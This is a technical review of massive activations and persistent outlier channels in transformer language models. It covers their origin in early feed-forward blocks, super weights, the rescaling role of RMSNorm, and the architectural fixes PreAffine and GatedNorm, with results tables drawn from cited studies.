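Comparisons between finished models do not settle what causes massive activations, but researchers can inspect every computation inside an open-weight model. The residual stream is a sum, so they can record what each block adds to it, find the block that contributes an extreme value, and trace that value back to the weights that produce it.

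### Rise, plateau and fall

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues tracked the three largest channels of the residual stream, along with the output of each block, in several LLaMA and Qwen models. In every model, one or two early blocks, which they call step-up blocks, add the massive activations. The middle blocks leave them almost unchanged. One or more step-down blocks near the end then add values of similar size and opposite sign, which returns the channels to an ordinary range.

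| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

These numbers count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, so odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks. Other papers count layers, each containing one block of each kind. Block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2 for Oh and colleagues, who count layers from 1, and of layer 1 for Mao and colleagues, who count from 0. The step-up entry for LLaMA3-8B comes from Oh and colleagues' result.

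Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block in the first fifth of the model. The step-down blocks are more varied. Some are attention blocks, and in Qwen3-14B the only step-down block is an attention block.

The position of the step-up block does not depend on the text. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B prompts ranging from mathematics problems to open-ended stories, and from about ten tokens to more than 1,000. The massive activations always appeared in layer 7. If they count layers from 1, this is block 14, as in the two larger Qwen3 models. When they removed the feed-forward block from that layer, the first token still developed raised values in the middle layers, but these faded with depth. Other blocks can therefore also produce outliers, but in this model they did not sustain them.

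Sun and colleagues found that the middle blocks' contributions to the affected channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which studies small networks such as a GPT trained on Shakespeare, reports that without residual connections, massive activations still arise in early layers but largely stop propagating.

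Dozens of later blocks fail to subtract the values, and the additive residual stream does not explain why. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, looked for the reason in the weights of three small Llama models and Qwen3-1.7B. A channel enters a block through one column of each input matrix, and if that column is close to zero, the block's output hardly depends on the channel's value. They scored each column by its squared length, on a scale where an average column gets 0.5 and a column of zeros gets 1.

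In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters, the massive channels score 0.75 in the value matrices and 0.63 in the gate and up-projections, at the layer where each channel's score is highest. These scores correspond to about 33% and 59% of the average squared weight. They call this reduction "read-blindness", which is a strong term because the reduction is only partial. The output matrices have no such reduction, so later blocks can still write to the massive channels. These blocks tend to write values with the same sign as the value already there.

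The reduction can also move from one matrix to another. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues kept the value matrices orthogonal throughout training, so they could not weight any channel more or less than the others. The reduction remained in the query, gate and up-projections, and the peak activation fell only from 2,270 to about 2,100.

Fewer studies examine the fall in massive activations. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, attribute it to negative eigenvalues in the late layer, directions in which the layer's effect points opposite to its input. Shi and colleagues found that, after the fall, the first token of Qwen3-4B develops massive activations again in the last two layers, but they do not establish why.

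### The quadratic amplifier

Sun and colleagues explain the output of the step-up block by multiplying out the SwiGLU formula. Let $x$ be the normalised input of one token, with the gains of RMSNorm absorbed into the weight matrices, so that $x$ has length $\sqrt d$. The block has several thousand intermediate units. For unit $j$, let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be its rows in the gate and up-projection matrices, and let $w_{kj}$ be the down-projection weight from that unit to channel $k$. The block then adds the following amount to channel $k$:

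$$y_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j^\top x)\,(u_j^\top x)$$

SiLU barely changes large positive numbers (5 becomes 4.97). If it acts as the identity on every unit that matters, the output becomes a quadratic form, which is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input channels:

$$y_k\approx x^\top U_k\,x,\qquad U_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,g_j u_j^\top$$

Since $x^\top U_k x$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose, and only the symmetric part $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$ affects it. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_n$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_n$, so

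$$y_k\approx\sum_n \lambda_n\,(s_n^\top x)^2$$

In the massive channels of LLaMA2-7B, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is far larger than the others. Keeping only that term, and writing $\theta$ for the angle between $x$ and its eigenvector $s_\star$, gives

$$y_k\approx\lambda_\star\,(s_\star^\top x)^2=\lambda_\star\,d\cos^2\theta$$

(The last line of the paper's derivation omits the square and has $\sqrt d\cos\theta$.) For a randomly oriented input, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_\star$. For a perfectly aligned input, the output is $\lambda_\star d$, which is 4,096 times as large in LLaMA2-7B. At that alignment, an eigenvalue of 0.64 would produce the model's peak of 2,622.

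Under this formula, massive activations occur in few channels because few of the matrices $U_k$ are large. Sun and colleagues found the large ones only in step-up and step-down blocks. In LLaMA3-8B, these matrices belong to channels 788, 1,384 and 4,062. The affected channels in LLaMA2-7B share nearly the same eigenvector $s_\star$, so one input direction triggers all of these channels. The ratio between two channels' activations is then the ratio of their eigenvalues, which is the same for every token that triggers them.

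The large matrices come from a few intermediate units with unusually large down-projection weights, whose gate and up-projection rows point in nearly the same direction. The reason this matters can be worked out for a single unit. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and $u$, the unit's symmetric matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues at most:

$$\tfrac12\,w\,|g|\,|u|\,(\cos\varphi+1)\quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\,w\,|g|\,|u|\,(\cos\varphi-1)$$

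When the two rows are parallel, the second eigenvalue is zero and all of the gain lies along one direction. When they are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal and opposite, each half the size of the nonzero eigenvalue in the parallel case.

Wang et al. reached a similar conclusion by approximating the relevant modules with a single matrix. They found that the matrix's leading right singular vector, the input direction it stretches most, triggers the extreme tokens.

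Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the quadratic account on their 1.28-billion-parameter Llama. They confirmed that the massive channels have larger dominant eigenvalues than ordinary channels, but these eigenvalues are only modestly dominant. The largest eigenvalue is typically 0.39 times the matrix's Frobenius norm, so its square is only about 15% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

They found less support for a distinctive shared direction. The absolute cosine between the trigger directions of massive channels was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for ordinary channels. Both are high, since random directions in 1,000 or more dimensions have an average absolute cosine below 0.03. The comparison averages over all layers, whereas Sun and colleagues describe the shared direction as a feature of the blocks that create and cancel massive activations, so it does not show whether the channels share a special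 direction in the step-up block.

In training, the weak gate and up-projection columns of massive channels seem to develop before the amplifier. These channels had unusually weak columns after 2,300 steps, but unusually large eigenvalues only after 4,500. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this order does not show that one causes the other.

### Why the first token triggers it

A large gain has an effect only when a token's vector points in the trigger direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so softmax gives it an attention weight of exactly 1 in every head. This makes its attention output a fixed linear function of its own normalised vector, whatever text follows. Later tokens also attend to earlier ones, so their outputs depend on the context. Sun and colleagues argue that this fixed map in the early attention blocks turns the first token's vector towards $s_\star$.

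They checked how general the effect is by placing each token in the vocabulary in first position:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Share with massive activations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 99.6% | 113 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 32,000 | 99.7% | 111 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,256 | 99.8% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 99.9% | 106 |
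| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 99.9% | 112 |

The same tokens rarely have massive activations in later positions, so in these models position matters far more than meaning. The test did not include Mistral-7B, where Oh and colleagues found a first word without massive activations.

Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them. Being the first token is therefore not quite enough to produce a massive activation, because the fixed map works on embeddings that training has shaped. Qwen2.5 has more than 20 times as many exceptions as Qwen3, although their vocabularies are almost the same size. If Sun and colleagues' explanation is right, Qwen2.5 should also have many more barely trained embeddings.

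The normalisation layer before the feed-forward block adds to the effect. Without learned gains, RMSNorm would give every token's vector the same length. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is much longer than the others after this normalisation, but only in layer 7, because its large values fall in channels with large gains. When they removed the normalisation, massive activations still appeared but were much smaller. Removing it also changes the overall scale of the block's input, so the test does not isolate the contribution of the gains.

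### Why delimiters trigger it

Sun and colleagues extend the explanation to full stops and newlines. The embeddings of these delimiters nearly align with the RMSNorm gains in the early attention blocks, so normalisation gives them unusually large values. In several heads, each delimiter then attends mostly to itself. Its attention output is close to what it would be in first position, and the same fixed map turns that output towards the trigger direction.

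*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* gives attention a smaller role, concluding that self-attention in LLaMA2-7B matters for the first token's extreme size but is insignificant for that of delimiters. It also adds the Chinese full stop and the start token to the list of tokens that become extreme in this model.

Attention must affect delimiters somehow, however, because only the first full stop or newline has massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Identical full stops have the same embedding, and normalisation and feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so only attention can make them differ. A delimiter may not need attention to trigger the amplifier, but something it receives through attention can evidently prevent this. Neither explanation covers this case in detail.

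### A single gating channel

The quadratic form gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$ because the two signs cancel, but a real SwiGLU block does not, since SiLU maps large negative numbers to almost zero. The quadratic form assumes that SiLU acts as the identity, which Mao and colleagues tested on six models. At the first token of random sequences, they compared the full vector of gate values before and after SiLU. If SiLU were the identity, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1.

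| Model | Cosine | Length ratio | Layer (from 0) | Gating channel | Sign | Dominant columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1 | 310 | + | 10,411 and 7,890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1 | 717 | + | 2,427 and 198 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 1 | 894 | + | 1,417 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | 2 | − | 0 and 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4 | 4,626 | − | 11,696 and 1,368 |
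| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1 | 1,395 | − | 5,601, 3,295 and 3,750 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption holds only in LLaMA-2-7B, and only approximately there. Sun and colleagues used that model for their main analysis. The test is stricter than the argument requires, because a few intermediate units can produce a massive activation and SiLU only needs to act as the identity on those units. The low figures for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are evidence against using a matrix $U_k$ summed over all units, but the output could still grow with the square of the input.

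The remaining columns of the table give Mao and colleagues' explanation. They traced the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B to what they call the gating channel, one channel of the feed-forward block's normalised input. In their example, channel 894 has a value of 8.8 at the first token, where every other channel is below 2 in magnitude, and values between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four tokens.

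To test whether the position of this large value matters, they fed the block random inputs. They drew each channel's value from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large numbers, and gave it a random sign. The output had massive activations when they swapped the largest value into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or 1,742. The largest output rose from about 40 to about 400 as they made the distribution more extreme.

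A theorem explains the growth. Write the input as $t\,e_i+r$, where $t$ is the value of channel $i$, $e_i$ is the unit vector for that channel and $r$ contains the other channels. As $t$ grows towards infinity,

$$F(t\,e_i+r)=t^2\sum_j\alpha_j\,\omega_j+o(t^2),\qquad \alpha_j=\begin{cases} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\lVert w_{:j}\rVert & \text{if } g_{ji}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_{:j}$ is the $j$-th column of the down-projection, $\lVert w_{:j}\rVert$ is its length, and $\omega_j$ is the column scaled to length 1. The remainder $o(t^2)$ grows more slowly than $t^2$. The proof divides the block's output by $t^2$ and uses the limits of its two factors, each divided by $t$, as $t$ grows. The up-projection value tends to $u_{ji}$, and the gate value after SiLU tends to $g_{ji}$ if that weight is positive and to zero if it is negative. For large negative $t$, the units with negative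 $g_{ji}$ stay open instead, which is why the gating channel has a sign.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one unit contributes nearly all of the sum. Mao and colleagues computed the coefficients $\alpha_j$ for all 2,048 input channels and found them most concentrated for channel 894, where column 1,417 accounts for 99.98% of their squared total. A large value in channel 894 therefore makes the block add a scaled copy of that column to the residual stream. The column has a few very large entries, which are in the same channels as the massive activations. Because the scan covers every input channel, it is stronger evidence that channel 894 is special than the random-input test, which used only two comparison channels.

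The squared growth turns a moderate difference in input into a large one in output. For values of 8.8 and 0.8, the ratio of squares is

$$\left(\frac{8.8}{0.8}\right)^2=121$$

If the first token's output were 400, the other token would get about 3.3 in the same channel. This is only a rough guide, since the theorem describes very large inputs and 0.8 is no larger than the values in many other channels. If we use the exact SiLU function but still ignore the other channels, the ratio between the two outputs is between 121 and about 203, depending on the gate weight.

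The two accounts are closely related. In Mao and colleagues' theorem, the coefficient of $t^2$ in output channel $k$ is the sum of $w_{kj}\,g_{ji}\,u_{ji}$ over the units with an open gate. The $i$-th diagonal entry of Sun and colleagues' matrix $U_k$ is the same sum over all units. The quadratic amplifier becomes the gating channel when the trigger direction lies almost along one channel and the sum includes only units with open gates.

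A test by Mao and colleagues suggests that this channel has less control over massive activations than they claim. They replaced its value at the first token with other numbers and measured attention to that token in the next layer. Attention stayed near its original level of 0.89 even at a value of −2.5, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Removing the large value was therefore not enough to remove the attention sink. Either other channels can also trigger the amplifier, or a much smaller activation is enough to attract attention.

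The channel was also harder to identify in QwQ-32B, where several of the channels that differed most between the first and second tokens already carried massive activations. Mao and colleagues skipped these and chose the next one. They acknowledge that explaining some models may require several gating channels.

### Weight outliers and super weights

Both explanations lead to unusually large entries in the down-projection. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, use the term super weights for the few such entries that a model cannot do without. They locate them by running one prompt and looking for a layer where the down-projection's input and output both have an extreme value. That extreme output is roughly one large intermediate value times one large weight.

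In the original LLaMA-7B, the super weight is at row 3,968 and column 7,003 of the down-projection in layer 2, counted from 0. Setting it to zero had far more effect than setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero, although some of those are larger:

| LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
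| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%, so the remaining quarter must come from other weights. Restoring the activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight acts on its output channel at every token, so it may also affect accuracy in ways that don't involve the massive activation.

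Yu and colleagues found the super weight of LLaMA2-7B in column 7,890, which is one of the two columns that Mao and colleagues identified with a different method, based on the gating channel. The super weight's row (2,533) is a massive channel, as are the rows of the super weights in LLaMA2-13B (4,743) and Mistral-7B (2,070). Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six.

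Picking the largest weights is not a reliable way to find super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that zeroing the published super weights severely damages all five models it tested. In five other models, including LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the largest down-projection entries had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues' method looks for weights that coincide with extreme activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, column 1,417 would be the obvious place to search.

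The gate and up-projections also matter because they produce the large intermediate value. In the step-up layer of Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues set to zero all but the five rows of each matrix that produce the largest intermediate values. Average perplexity rose from 8.2 to 21. When they instead zeroed only those five rows, it rose to 123. Most of what this block contributes to prediction depends on the few units that create massive activations. In Mixtral-8x7B, the layer where massive activations arise sends the start token to one of its eight experts with much higher probability than to any other.

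### Changing the feed-forward block

Tracing weights in a trained model can show how SwiGLU produces massive activations, but not whether a model without SwiGLU would avoid them. Three groups trained models that differ only in the feed-forward design. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of the DCLM web-text dataset. They replaced SwiGLU with a two-layer GELU block, with a single linear layer, or with additional attention blocks:

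| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Two-layer GELU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention only | 637 | 10.8 |

Massive activations appeared in all four models, so they don't require SwiGLU or any other feed-forward block. With SwiGLU and GELU, most of the growth happens in one step, while the linear and attention-only models build up smaller values over many layers.

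The GELU result also limits what the quadratic account can explain. For large inputs, the output of a GELU block grows only in proportion to its input, yet its peak (3,369) is almost as high as with SwiGLU (3,818). Large enough weights can produce a large gain without squaring. The difference between the two peaks is too small to interpret, since changes to the training settings alone moved the SwiGLU peak between 1,447 and 12,275. The linear and attention-only peaks are well below that range.

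Qiu and colleagues made a smaller change in models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. They replaced SiLU with the sigmoid function, which gives the older GLU design. A sigmoid gate lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot enlarge the up-projection value. The largest activation at the end of training was 1,300 with GLU and 6,000 with SwiGLU. Earlier in training, the figures had reached around 10,000 and more than 40,000, respectively.

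The GLU model's final loss was 0.011 higher than the SwiGLU model's, or about 1.1% more perplexity. According to Qiu and colleagues, this is because large values help rescale the other channels during normalisation. In models with gated attention, replacing SwiGLU with GLU reduced the peak activation from 2,800 to 800 and the loss by 0.002. Gated attention suppresses massive activations, so those peaks come mainly from persistent outlier channels. The choice between SwiGLU and GLU therefore seems to affect the size of both kinds of outlier.

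Mukhopadhyay and colleagues kept SwiGLU in their 1.28-billion-parameter Llama but set its gate and up-projections to random orthogonal matrices and froze them throughout training. The peak fell from 2,270 to 681, and perplexity improved from 14.21 to 13.67. The model still developed 11 massive channels, one more than before, even though training could no longer align the gate and up-projection rows with each other.

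## Channels that are large for every token and how normalisation uses them

Step-up blocks explain why a few tokens carry massive activations, but not why some channels are persistent outliers, because most tokens never trigger the amplifier. Persistent channels can reach a similar size. Qiu and colleagues trained a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention, which suppresses massive activations. Channel 304 was still consistently larger than the others across tokens, and the residual stream peaked at 1,960.

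### Removing massive activations alone

Kaul and colleagues used controlled training runs to argue that the two phenomena are separate. They trained small GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models with ordinary softmax, and again with a variant called softmax-1. This variant adds 1 to the denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1, and can all be close to zero when no token is useful to that head. The table gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers. The last column is the share of query–head pairs in which the first token receives the most attention.

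| Model | Attention | Peak at first token | Peak at other tokens | First token dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M parameters | softmax | 1,856 | 267 | 48.9% |
| | softmax-1 | 305 | 259 | 2.1% |
| GPT-2, 130M | softmax | 7,018 | 1,015 | 52.7% |
| | softmax-1 | 1,134 | 968 | 2.4% |
| LLaMA-2, 130M | softmax | 4,623 | 1,627 | 10.5% |
| | softmax-1 | 1,340 | 1,230 | 1.6% |

In both GPT-2 models, softmax-1 cut the first token's peak by 84% and the other tokens' peak by 5% or less. The first token then looked much like the rest, so most of its remaining peak probably came from the persistent channels. In the larger GPT-2, a different optimiser more than halved the peak at other tokens, but the first token still dominated 42% of query–head pairs.

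The separation is less clean in the LLaMA-2 model, where the other tokens' peak fell by 24%. Kaul and colleagues call the two phenomena unrelated, a stronger claim than their results support. The same channel can also be involved in both, as channel 1,423 is in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next have persistent channels without prominent massive activations, but they differ from older models in many ways. Qiu and colleagues made a closer comparison by replacing softmax attention with linear attention in their 2-billion-parameter models. This eliminated the massive activations and lowered the peak activation from 6,000 to 510, but persistent channels remained, so these channels do not depend on attention weights that must sum to 1. All these models still normalise the residual stream.

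### How a large channel shrinks the others

Qiu and colleagues propose that a model uses persistent channels to control how strongly the other channels enter the next block, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. RMSNorm divides every channel by the root mean square of all the channels, so increasing the magnitude of one channel shrinks the others in the normalised output.

Take a hidden vector with 4,096 channels, of which 4,095 have the value 1 and one has the value 80. Its root-mean-square size is

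$$\mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{4095\cdot 1^2+80^2}{4096}}\approx 1.60$$

Each ordinary channel becomes 1/1.60, or about 0.62. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Outlier channel before normalisation | Each other channel after | Outlier channel after | Outlier channel after a gain of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 33.9 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 0.62 | 50.0 | 0.20 |
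| 1,000 | 0.06 | 63.9 | 0.26 |

Only the ratio between the outlier and the rest matters, because RMSNorm removes any overall scale.

The last column shows why the gain is important. Without a small gain, an outlier with a value of 80 would make up 61% of the squared length of the next block's input, and the total length would be the same as before. A gain of 0.004 reduces the outlier from 50 to 0.20, and its share of the squared length to less than 0.01%. The next block then receives the other channels in their original proportions, at 62% of their usual strength.

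Qiu and colleagues point out that attention sinks have a similar pattern. A sink token receives a large share of the attention but has a small value vector, so it adds little to the output while reducing the weight left for other tokens.

### The bound and its assumptions

Qiu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the size of the normalised vector. Suppose that there is a single outlier channel $o$, that it accounts for a fraction $r=|x_o|/\lVert x\rVert$ of the vector's length, and that its gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain, $g_{\max}$. If $y$ is the output of RMSNorm, then

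$$\mathrm{RMS}(y)\le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

When $\epsilon$ is below 1, the right-hand side falls as the outlier grows. For the outlier of 80, $r$ is about 0.78, and the bound is 0.62 times $g_{\max}$ if the gain is negligible. The derivation does not cover LayerNorm's mean subtraction or added bias.

A falling upper bound does not prove that the vector itself shrinks. An exact version follows from the definition of RMSNorm:

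$$\mathrm{RMS}(y)^2=r^2g_o^2+(1-r^2)\,\bar g^2$$

Here $\bar g^2$ is the average squared gain of the other channels, weighted by their squared values. If the other channels stay fixed, enlarging the outlier shrinks the output exactly when $|g_o|$ is smaller than $\bar g$. The output cannot shrink below $|g_o|$, however large the outlier becomes. A gain of 0.004 therefore lets the output shrink almost to zero, while a gain of 0.7 allows only a modest reduction.

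The formula also implies that if a persistent channel reduced the other channels by the same factor at every token, the model could make the same predictions without it, because smaller gains in the other channels would have the same effect. The channel can therefore help the finished model only if its size relative to the others varies from token to token. If that ratio is constant, any benefit must come during training. Observing that a channel is large at nearly every token does not show which of these is the case.

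### Small gains in large channels

Qiu and colleagues found that most gains in the 24.6-billion-parameter model are close to 1, but the gain of channel 304 deviates from 1 in every layer and falls as low as 0.004. This is the pattern that rescaling requires.

The usual test for persistent outliers can miss such a channel. The model has 2,048 channels, so no normalised entry can exceed about 45 before the gain, and a gain of 0.004 reduces that limit to 0.18. Dettmers and colleagues looked for values of at least 6.0, mostly in normalised inputs, so their test would miss channel 304 wherever its gain is this small. "Outlier features" in normalised inputs and "residual sinks" in the residual stream therefore overlap, but a channel can belong to one category without the other.

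Learned gains can also create outlier channels. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* counts a channel as an outlier if its mean is more than four standard deviations above the average of the whole activation matrix and its own standard deviation is below one third. In the first layer of LLaMA-13B, dividing each token's vector by its overall size added no outlier channels by this test, but multiplying by the gains did. Replacing the responsible gains with their average reduced the number of outlier channels.

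Unusual gains matter to a trained model. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, replacing gains more than four standard deviations from the mean with the mean value raised perplexity from 7.83 to 11.42, while changing the same number of randomly chosen gains raised it only to 7.91. The experiment replaced unusual gains of every kind together, so it does not test the role of very small ones separately.

A model can also silence a channel by shrinking the matching column of the next weight matrix. A gain of 0.004 has the same effect as dividing that column by 250. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that gains add nothing to what a pre-norm model can compute, because each one can be multiplied into the next weight matrix. Gains still affect training, however. A 120-million-parameter Llama without them ended with a loss about 0.015 higher, even after the researchers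 retuned the learning rate.

This equivalence helps reconcile the rescaling hypothesis with results from Kaul and colleagues, who gave each normalisation layer in their main experiments a single gain shared by all channels. A shared gain cannot suppress only the outlier, yet persistent channels still appeared. In a separate comparison of 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, replacing per-channel gains with a shared gain reduced the peak only from 629 to 432. If rescaling occurs in models with a shared gain, the weight matrices must suppress the outlier. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found weakened weight columns for massive channels in their Llama models, though the reduction was far less than 250-fold.

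### Gain suppression in all large channels

McClendon and colleagues found that the largest channels in their 51-million-parameter LayerNorm model all had reduced gains. The gain of the channel with the massive activation fell from about 1.0 early in training to 0.69 at the end. The eight largest channels all had gains between about 0.65 and 0.84, compared with a median of about 1.25 for the bulk of channels, and gain decreased as magnitude increased across all channels. The low gain of the massive-activation channel therefore doesn't, by itself, show that this channel has a special role of contributing to the normalisation denominator and then being scaled down.

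A low gain is therefore weak evidence that a particular channel has a dedicated rescaling role, since low gain may just accompany large size. The finding does not rule out rescaling, because several large channels can raise the denominator together. For example, two channels of magnitude 57 have almost the same effect as one of magnitude 80.

The two studies differ greatly in how much an outlier can shrink the normalised vector. With a gain of 0.69 in the outlier and 1.25 elsewhere, even an arbitrarily large outlier could reduce the vector only to about 55% of its usual size. With a gain of 0.004, it could reduce the vector to less than 1%. McClendon and colleagues also ranked channels by their size at the attention sink, in a small model, so their result may not apply to the persistent channels of a model with 24.6 billion parameters.

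### Moving the outlier into a learned vector

If the purpose of a persistent channel is to enlarge the denominator, the large value does not have to be in the residual stream. Qiu and colleagues tested this with PreAffine, which multiplies the vector by a learned factor $a_j$ in each channel before normalisation:

$$\mathrm{PreAffine}(x)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(a\odot x)$$

$a$ affects the denominator, unlike an ordinary gain. In the trained model, the factor for channel 1,326 reached 7.19. In the worked example above, multiplying a residual value of 11.1 by 7.19 would have the same effect as an outlier of 80, and the other channels would again fall to 0.62. The channel's ordinary gain was only 0.06, so the model amplified the channel before normalisation and suppressed it afterwards.

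In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, PreAffine lowered the peak of the residual stream from 2,800 to 640. The final loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the peak fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single channel remained persistently high.

The larger model developed high activations early in training even with PreAffine, but they soon subsided. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the learned factors may still have been too small at first, so the model had to rely on large values in the residual stream. The timing fits their hypothesis.

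### Adding an explicit gate

PreAffine still needs large numbers inside the normalisation layer. GatedNorm gives the model a direct way to scale down the normalised vector instead:

$$y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x),\qquad y'=y\odot\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1y)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives each channel a multiplier between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. The matrix $W_1$ compresses the vector, for example to 16 numbers, and $W_2$ expands it again. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the gates add 3.7 million parameters, or about 0.2%. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the total constant, and tested the gate in four settings:

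| Base model | Addition | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated softmax attention, SwiGLU | none | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated softmax attention, GLU | none | 800 | 1.955 |
| | PreAffine | 150 | 1.952 |
| | GatedNorm | 280 | 1.948 |
| Linear attention, SwiGLU | none | 510 | 1.933 |
| | GatedNorm | 110 | 1.929 |
| Gated hybrid attention, SwiGLU | none | 1,100 | 1.921 |
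| | GatedNorm | 780 | 1.918 |

GatedNorm lowered both the peak and the loss each time. The loss fell by 0.003 to 0.007, which reduces perplexity by about 0.3% to 0.7%. These are small differences between single reported losses, so their consistent direction is more informative than any one comparison. The peak is only a rough measure of channels that are large for every token, because it is a single value that can come from any token. GatedNorm still leaves substantial outliers in the hybrid model.

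Lower peaks alone do not explain the better losses. In the GLU models, GatedNorm reached a lower loss than PreAffine despite having a higher peak. When Qiu and colleagues used a single sigmoid gate value for the whole vector, persistent channels shrank about as much as with a separate value for each channel, but performance stayed close to the baseline.

A single gate value scales all ordinary channels by the same amount, which is almost exactly what an outlier does through RMSNorm. Adding this gate makes the outliers smaller, which is good evidence for the rescaling hypothesis. The extra performance seems to come from the finer control of separate gates.

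Gains also changed as expected under the hypothesis. The gain furthest from 1 was 0.73 with GatedNorm, 0.06 with PreAffine and 0.004 in the baseline. Qiu and colleagues interpret the gain of 0.73 as a sign that suppression is no longer needed, but McClendon and colleagues report a similar gain, 0.69, as suppression in their model.

In the abstract of a later talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu describes outliers as "essential mechanisms for high-dimensional rescaling". The gate experiments support the narrower claim that large persistent channels can be replaced if the model has another way to rescale its inputs.

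### Results at 7 and 24 billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison in two larger hybrid models. One has 7.4 billion parameters, uses 1.7 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The other has 24.6 billion parameters, uses 2.7 billion for each token, and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual ability. The 4-bit columns show scores with both weights and activations stored in 4 bits. SmoothQuant reduces large activation channels by a fixed factor and enlarges the matching weights to compensate.

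| Design | 7.4B, 16-bit | 24.6B, 16-bit | 24.6B, 4-bit | 24.6B, 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 41.73 | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| with PreAffine | 42.85 | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| with GatedNorm | 43.11 | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

At 16 bits, GatedNorm raised the average benchmark score by 1.4 points in the smaller model and 2.1 in the larger. More than a third of the larger model's gain came from one benchmark, MATH, where its score rose from 53.9 to 62.7. Without MATH, its average gain would be about 1.4 points.

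With 4-bit storage, the GatedNorm model lost 1.4 points, the baseline 1.8 and PreAffine 3.2. Most of GatedNorm's lead over the baseline at 4 bits was therefore already present at 16 bits. The difference in robustness is clearer on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, where the baseline lost 7.4 points and GatedNorm 2.9.

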